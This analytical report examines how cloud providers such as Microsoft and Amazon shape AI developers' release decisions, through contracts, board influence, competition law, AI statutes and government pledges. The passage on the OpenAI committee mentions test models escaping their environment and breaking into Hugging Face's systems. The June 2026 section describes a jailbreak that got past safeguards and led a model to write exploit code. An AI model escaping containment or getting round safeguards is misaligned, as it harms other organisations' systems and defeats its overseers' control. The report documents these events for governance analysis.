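Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could discuss products directly with Sam Altman. In January that year, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked whether Microsoft had a preference, and Nadella answered that "getting this in place sooner is best". OpenAI launched the subscription on 1 February. The exchange doesn't prove that Microsoft changed the date, because OpenAI was short of computing capacity and Altman already had reason to hurry. Two of OpenAI's own directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, by contrast, had learned of ChatGPT's original launch from screenshots on social media, so they had no chance to stop it beforehand.

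On 17 November 2023 the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft's executives learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The directors could legally dismiss him without consulting Microsoft, but their decision stood for less than five days.

GeekWire reconstructed Microsoft's response from text messages and depositions. By Saturday evening, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and was ready to register it on Monday morning. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the shares they would lose by leaving. On Sunday night, after OpenAI's board had appointed another interim chief executive, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key staff.

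This made it very hard for the directors to refuse to reinstate Altman. Employees who leave a start-up usually lose their unvested shares, which discourages them from leaving together. Microsoft was ready to cover that loss. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied OpenAI's compute. If the directors had refused, most of the same people might have continued much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them.

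On Tuesday, Altman and Microsoft executives texted about possible new directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, answered "Strong strong no" to another. Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" OpenAI announced his return that night.

GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto", which may be a little too strong. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Summers, but Summers still joined the board. The public copies of the messages hide the names of the people who were not chosen, so we cannot tell whether Microsoft's objections kept anyone off the board. Musk's lawyers also selected the exhibits to support his case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

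Altman might have returned even without Microsoft's offer. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman that they would resign, and other companies would gladly have hired them. Nadella testified that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that his main fear was losing them to a competitor. The board had also explained itself badly, and it had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour rather than to stop a particular model. The episode was an imperfect test of whether safety-minded directors can resist a commercial partner. But it does show that Microsoft had bargaining power without having a vote, since Altman asked whether it could accept the people who would oversee him.

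### The observer seat

Microsoft then accepted a non-voting observer seat on the new board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, writing to OpenAI that the role had "provided insights into the board's activities without compromising its independence" and was no longer necessary. Microsoft did not mention competition law in the letter, which is quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board*, but an unnamed source at the FTC told Reuters that Microsoft saw "significant potential antitrust exposure".

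Without an observer on OpenAI's board, Microsoft no longer had someone there who could tell it about a safety dispute between the directors and management. It still had influence through its compute, its licence and its veto over major decisions. When lawyers asked about OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on the board but that its approval rights covered the restructuring.

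### What the British competition authority found

British merger law covers this kind of influence. An investor has "material influence" if it can affect a company's commercial policy, even without a majority of votes or a seat on the board. At the next level, "de facto control", the investor determines that policy in practice. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate when an investor first acquires material influence and again if it moves up to control.

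The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after Altman's return. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. In November 2024 it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It made no finding on Amazon's influence over Anthropic, because it decided in September 2024 that the companies' British business was too small to give it jurisdiction.

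In the Microsoft decision, the CMA found that a cloud provider can influence a developer without electing its directors. The Google decision is less useful now because the CMA made it before Google agreed to its latest investments and Anthropic committed to long-term spending on Google's cloud. All three decisions were about whether competition law applied, so the CMA had no reason to ask whether Microsoft or Google could delay or force the release of a dangerous model.

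### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI that directly address releases. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business. After the attorneys general objected, it instead created a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, and each attorney general set conditions for not opposing the change.

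The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It can do this even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the corporation's board but can attend all of its meetings.

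On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Most companies could not adopt such a rule, because their directors must act in shareholders' interests. The rule would also give OpenAI's directors a good answer if Microsoft complained that a delay had cost it money. But it is hard to enforce, because a director worried about revenue can describe a launch as good for the mission.

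California's attorney general can enforce these promises in court. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court over any dispute and cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. These terms make the agreement much firmer than the non-binding memorandum that Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the month before. Members of the public have no right to sue under the California agreement. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

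The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so it is less clear what would happen after one. The attorney general's office also has limited means of discovering a breach. It can meet senior managers every quarter and must receive notice of major changes to the company, but OpenAI did not promise to send it test results or report each release. If managers ignored the committee, the office might first hear of it from a whistleblower.

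According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. This is the best evidence from either developer that a body outside management has delayed a release. Kolter did not give enough detail to judge how serious the problems were or how long the delays lasted.

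Critics doubt that the committee is independent enough to prevail in a more serious dispute. When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is partial evidence against that claim. But a former OpenAI employee, Page Hedley, pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards were identical except for Kolter, so every other committee member also sits on the board of the corporation the committee supervises. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 it would name a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and had not yet done so by September. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the committee had its own staff.

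The power to halt a release cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee oversees development as well as releases, so it could have demanded better precautions. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

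The conditions could also change. The nonprofit's board can give up its controlling shares. California's attorney general would receive 21 days' notice before the board agreed to a change of control, but the agreement does not expressly let the attorney general veto it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because investors disliked it. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares by 2027.

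### Whether a halt would bind Microsoft

The California agreement applies only to its parties, so a halt would stop OpenAI from selling a model but would not by itself affect Microsoft's licence. The committee supervises only OpenAI and the companies it controls, not Microsoft.

The outcome would probably depend on whether Microsoft already had the weights. If it did not, the committee could tell OpenAI not to hand them over. Microsoft might then sue OpenAI for breaking the licence, but the model would stay off the market during the dispute. If Microsoft did have the weights, OpenAI would need a licence term that suspended Microsoft's right to use them. Without one, OpenAI could still seek a court order, but its case would be much weaker.

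OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to accept the committee's halts as a condition of the licence, since it was negotiating with California and Microsoft at the same time. It signed the California agreement on 27 October 2025 and announced the new Microsoft agreement the next day. The companies announced only that "appropriate safety guardrails" would apply to models built after AGI. The contract may contain more, but Microsoft would have had good reason to resist a clause that let a committee of another company's board suspend its products.

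Even if Microsoft had a clear legal right to release a model that the committee had halted, it might choose not to. If the model caused harm, injured people could cite the halt as proof that Microsoft knew of the danger. The release would also anger a partner whose future models Microsoft wants. These reasons are strong when the danger is obvious but weaker when experts disagree and a competitor has just launched something similar. Microsoft went ahead with the India test although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

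### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the job of protecting its mission. The Trust has five seats, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds one share, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

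The Trust's share carries no other votes, so the trustees cannot use it to halt a release. They would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them. That might work against a company that repeatedly neglected safety, but it would be slow if a launch were a few days away. The directors also have more to weigh than OpenAI's do. Anthropic told investors that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The directors can decide that safety matters most, but they may not ignore the shareholders.

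| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body that protects the mission | Safety and Security Committee | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Power over a release | Can halt it | Can replace a majority of the directors |
| What directors consider on safety | The mission only | The mission, shareholders and people affected |
| Who can weaken the body | The nonprofit's board, after notice to the attorneys general | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
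| Outsiders who can sue | Attorneys general | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

Delaware law lets shareholders sue over how a public benefit corporation strikes this balance, but only if they own enough stock. For a listed company, $2 million worth is sufficient, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Amazon and Google easily qualify. They would be more likely to sue Anthropic for being too cautious than too reckless, since a delay would cost them money. They would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision and have no conflict of interest. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

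Before the listing, it was unclear whether investors could remove the Trust's powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the Trust, said that a large enough majority of shareholders would serve as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would rise over time. Fortune also reported in June 2026 that investors had such a power. But the forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* read the company's charter as preventing Anthropic from disempowering the Trust for as long as its special shares existed, though the post said this "seems crazy".

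The listing gave the founders much more power over the Trust's future. They elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and Mowshowitz concluded that they can overrule the Trust if the employees agree. Amazon and Google have no part in that decision, so they cannot vote to weaken the Trust if it delays a profitable model. Each founder also has money at stake, with about 240 million shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings.

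The founders can lose control. If most of them cannot agree how to vote their joint share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The Trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

The Trust already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. This does not prove that the trustees were powerless, because they may have agreed with the change. Their power would be tested more clearly if the directors they had elected dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Amazon or Google could then offer to hire Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's. But Anthropic has more than one source of compute, unlike OpenAI in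 2023, which had only Microsoft. Anthropic also has enough cash to survive a quarrel with either Amazon or Google. The directors would probably have more to fear from the founders and employees, who could vote to overrule the Trust.

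## Public law and government pledges: duties that do not depend on the contract

Neither a cloud provider nor a developer can excuse the other from obeying the law, although the provider can waive its rights under a contract and the developer can rewrite its own safety policy. The main AI safety laws put nearly all of their duties on the company that develops a model. A cloud provider that only hosts the model has far fewer duties, even if it runs the machines and reviews customers' prompts.

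### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates general-purpose AI models, most strictly those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a level that leading models had reached by 2023. The company responsible for the model, which the Act calls the provider, must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure" from attack.

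Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX own much of the physical infrastructure that runs Claude, but Anthropic has the duty to protect it. Anthropic therefore needs contract terms that require these companies to cooperate. A contract can divide the work between the companies, and it might make Amazon reimburse Anthropic for a fine that Amazon's carelessness caused, but the regulator would still hold Anthropic responsible.

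A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Amazon does not become a provider merely by listing Claude on Bedrock, but it could become one by modifying a model heavily. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a developer has kept its model out of the EU, a company that builds the model into a product it sells there can also become responsible.

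The one-third rule rarely catches ordinary fine-tuning. If OpenAI trained a model with 3 × 10^26 calculations, a cloud provider would become the provider of a modified version only if it used more than 10^26 calculations to modify the model. A fine-tuning run of 10^23 would use a thousandth of that. The rule sensibly spares small businesses that adapt a model to their own work. But the amount of compute is a poor guide to danger, because a short run can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

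The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level of $17.0 billion for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

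Companies can follow the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The three large cloud providers signed as developers of their own models, so their signatures add no duties for the Claude or GPT models they host.

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. The published Microsoft–OpenAI terms contain no such deadline. If someone stole OpenAI's weights from a Microsoft data centre, OpenAI would have to report the theft to the regulator within five days of learning of it. If Microsoft were slow to warn OpenAI, the report could therefore be delayed without OpenAI violating the Code.

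Under NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, cloud providers must themselves manage security risks and warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These duties are the same whether a server holds model weights or hotel bookings. They cover a break-in at the data centre, but not a customer's use of a hosted model to plan a break-in elsewhere.

### California and New York

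California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

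SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the state can enforce a promise that no business partner could. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for this law, so California may not be able to enforce every commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 would not stop a developer from dropping a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

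The law also bars developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. This rule might have helped the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo to warn them, but it is not clear that it would have protected the newspaper interview that made the India test widely known.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity and the documents a lawsuit might reveal than about the fine.

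New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The deadline is shorter than California's, which gives developers another reason to demand prompt warnings from their cloud providers. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

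| Law | Who owes the duties | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of the model | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud provider, among others | Manage security risks, report incidents | National authorities | At least 2% of turnover or €10 million for the most important companies |
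| California SB 53 | Developer | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Publish a framework, report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither state law imposes safety duties on a company merely for hosting someone else's model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are covered only if they train large enough models themselves. As in Europe, a contract can divide the work and cost of compliance, but it cannot transfer the developer's duty to the cloud provider.

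### What companies pledged in 2023 and 2024

The cloud providers have accepted broader responsibilities in pledges to governments than in law. In July 2023, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Eight more, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined them that September, according to a copy of the official fact sheet on Longterm Wiki. The first seven companies promised to test new frontier models internally and externally before release and to protect unreleased model weights.

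These promises left the division of work between partners unclear. When Microsoft described its policies to the British government that October, it wrote that its answers and OpenAI's "should be read together" for a full account of how the companies handled OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. An official would have had to compare these two non-contractual documents to find out which company had failed to do something.

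At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the three large cloud providers, promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Most of the partnership announcements lack this kind of trigger and consequence. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them, and no government can fine it for judging wrongly.

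OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports on the company's own progress. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. American and British government institutes had tested its o1 model, so the company was not relying only on its own judgement. OpenAI also listed "alerting partners" among its safeguards, but did not name the partners or say what it would tell them.

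### The accord of September 2026

The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated a draft, according to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

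| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | US accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpaceX (through xAI before 2026) | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes any problems.

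The original text had no timetable, but on 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

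These dates make the promises easier to check, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no findings for two years, and still have kept its promise. The accord includes no penalties, and each company chooses its own auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to the accord, laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but the companies did not promise to support any.

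Microsoft's and Amazon's absence limits what auditors can examine. Anthropic's pledge covers Claude wherever customers use it, but on Bedrock, Amazon's staff review the conversations that classifiers flag. Anthropic's auditor can examine Anthropic's own controls but would need Amazon's permission to examine those reviews. OpenAI's auditor would likewise need Microsoft's permission to examine Microsoft's filters for GPT on Azure. If the contracts do not already give auditors this access, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to negotiate it.

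### How the US government withdrew two models in June 2026

The American government has done more than ask for pledges. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, after a warning from Amazon.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. The US government, the British AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards.

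Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of those safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials and then spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

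It is unclear how deliberate this was. Herrera and Nolan's sources said the call was about something else, but Axios reported that Amazon called officials that night to share its findings. Fortune (2026) noted that Politico had quoted a source saying the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon told GeekWire only that governments often sought its advice on security risks and that it did not discuss the details.

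The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required government approval before any foreign national could use either model and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

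Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and they were offline by 10 p.m. Cloud providers could not easily have checked either, because they often do not know who uses their customers' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to assess users' nationality.

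Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that the same standard, applied to every frontier developer, would stop nearly all new releases because no company could make its safeguards perfect.

After the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more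 harmless requests.

If these tests are right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, since an attacker could have used another model. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a strong interest in the result. Officials also had to decide before anyone had run them. They knew that someone had bypassed the safeguards within two days of launch, and that the same model without its safeguards was better at hacking than almost any human expert.

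The order was effective in practice, but its legal basis was weaker. Commerce did not publish it, although a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The most likely legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, was Commerce's power to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used that power to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The government lifted the order before any court tested it.

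### What the cloud providers did in June

The order was addressed to Anthropic, and the published accounts mention no separate letter to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud providers still had good reason to cooperate, because American export law also penalizes anyone who knowingly helps someone else violate it.

Anthropic probably did not need the same help from each cloud provider. When AWS (2026) announced Fable, it offered customers access through Bedrock or through a separate Claude platform on AWS that Anthropic operates. Anthropic could switch off the separate platform itself. It also operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry. Amazon runs Bedrock, so Amazon may have had to switch the models off there. Anthropic did not say in either statement who switched the models off on each cloud or how long it took.

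Customers who used Fable through cloud providers also waited longer for it to return. Anthropic restored the model on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". If any of Anthropic's partners had a release term like the one in the FTC study, either the term did not cover a relaunch or the partner did not insist on it.

The withdrawal is the clearest known case of a cloud provider finding a safety problem in a partner's model and prompting a response that kept the model off the market. Amazon did this without using any known contract right. It could have removed Fable from Bedrock, but customers could still have bought the model from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. The government removed it everywhere within hours, including from Amazon's catalogue.

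Even so, a call to the government is not a good substitute for a contract. Amazon had no control over what officials did with its warning, and it is unclear whether Jassy expected them to act as they did. As a large investor in Anthropic, Amazon also had a financial reason to prefer that the problem be fixed quietly. Because Amazon builds its own models, other developers have a reason to distrust its tests of their models.

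Anthropic responded by starting to write, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, a shared standard for scoring jailbreaks. Its draft would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first measure.

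Such a score could be useful in partnership contracts. For example, a developer could promise to suspend a model on every cloud within a day if a jailbreak scored above an agreed level, with an outside expert settling disputes over the score. Anthropic has promised only to start putting preliminary fixes in place immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks. It has also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and prompt warnings of significant jailbreaks. These are public pledges, and Anthropic did not offer its cloud partners the same early access.

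### The Defense Department dispute

Governments can also press a developer to loosen its restrictions. Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Herrera and Nolan report that when the talks failed, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which no US company had been labelled before. The label barred the military and its contractors from using Claude on defence work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

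The government has a serious argument. Elected officials, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how the military uses its tools, and a company that forbids a use the law permits is replacing the legislature's judgement with its own. But refusing to buy from a company is milder than telling other businesses not to use its product on defence work. The label also made safety restrictions riskier for any developer that might want them.

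The label was awkward for Amazon, Google and Microsoft because all three sell cloud services to the Defense Department. According to Herrera and Nolan, they had to keep Claude out of that work but could continue selling it to other customers. All three kept working with Anthropic and still sell Claude. Google agreed to buy more Anthropic shares in March, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the first companies to receive Mythos Preview in April.

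The dispute exposed a risk for any developer that relies on partners with large government contracts. If a government cannot persuade the developer, it may be able to threaten the partner's business instead. The partner would then have to choose between the developer's usage policy and a valuable customer, and no published partnership term requires the partner to support the developer.

### Whether cloud providers should have legal duties of their own

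Policymakers have considered putting duties directly on cloud providers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a frontier model. The operators would also have needed a way to shut off those customers' computing promptly. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when they trained certain large models. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

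Microsoft did not sign the voluntary accord, but it is now asking for compulsory rules. In its December 2026 policy paper, Microsoft argued that safety could not "rest with model developers alone", because compute providers and other companies see different risks and control different safeguards. It wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and to limit AI that does AI research with little human supervision. For the most dangerous capabilities, a government could start by demanding more information and testing, and eventually restrict access to compute. Cloud providers, including Microsoft, would largely have to enforce such a restriction.

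Microsoft also wants high-risk systems to have an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or shut them down. A cloud provider could be well placed to operate one because it controls the machines. This would fill a gap in the contracts, since no published term gives a cloud provider the right to stop a dangerous system in an emergency.

The company has supported strict rules before, backing an internationally coordinated licensing system for highly capable models in 2023. It also has a commercial interest in this proposal, because small competitors would find compliance harder. That interest does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine the details carefully.

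Critics of such rules worry about delay and cost, since a developer would still owe compute payments while waiting for a government test. A law could limit this cost by giving the testers a deadline and covering only the few models at the frontier. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that holding back technology would leave the United States behind, and that criminals do not care about export rules. He would rather improve the defences of the systems that attackers target.

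How much privacy customers lose depends on what the cloud provider has to look for. The provider can tell from its billing records that a customer has rented enough chips to train a frontier model. To find out whether the customer is training something dangerous, it might have to inspect the customer's code and data, which businesses pay it to keep private. A duty to report very large purchases would therefore intrude much less than a duty to detect dangerous training.

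A more difficult objection is that if the law let Amazon or SpaceX cut off any model it judged unsafe, the company could use that power against its competitors. Leaving the judgement to a government agency would avoid that conflict of interest but give the agency power over every developer.

The events of 2026 show why developers might fear that power. In February, the administration punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen its restrictions, and in June it withdrew Anthropic's models through an unpublished order. The administration's framework for reviewing new models, which supports an executive order of 2 June, was also confidential. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump to ask for the framework's release.

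On the night of the withdrawal, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Mandatory testing would not provide such a process by itself. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch and still ordered the withdrawal three days after the launch. A better law would specify which test results justify blocking a model and give the developer a quick way to appeal. It would also specify what each cloud provider must do when an order arrives, so that a model withdrawn from one cloud does not remain on sale on another.
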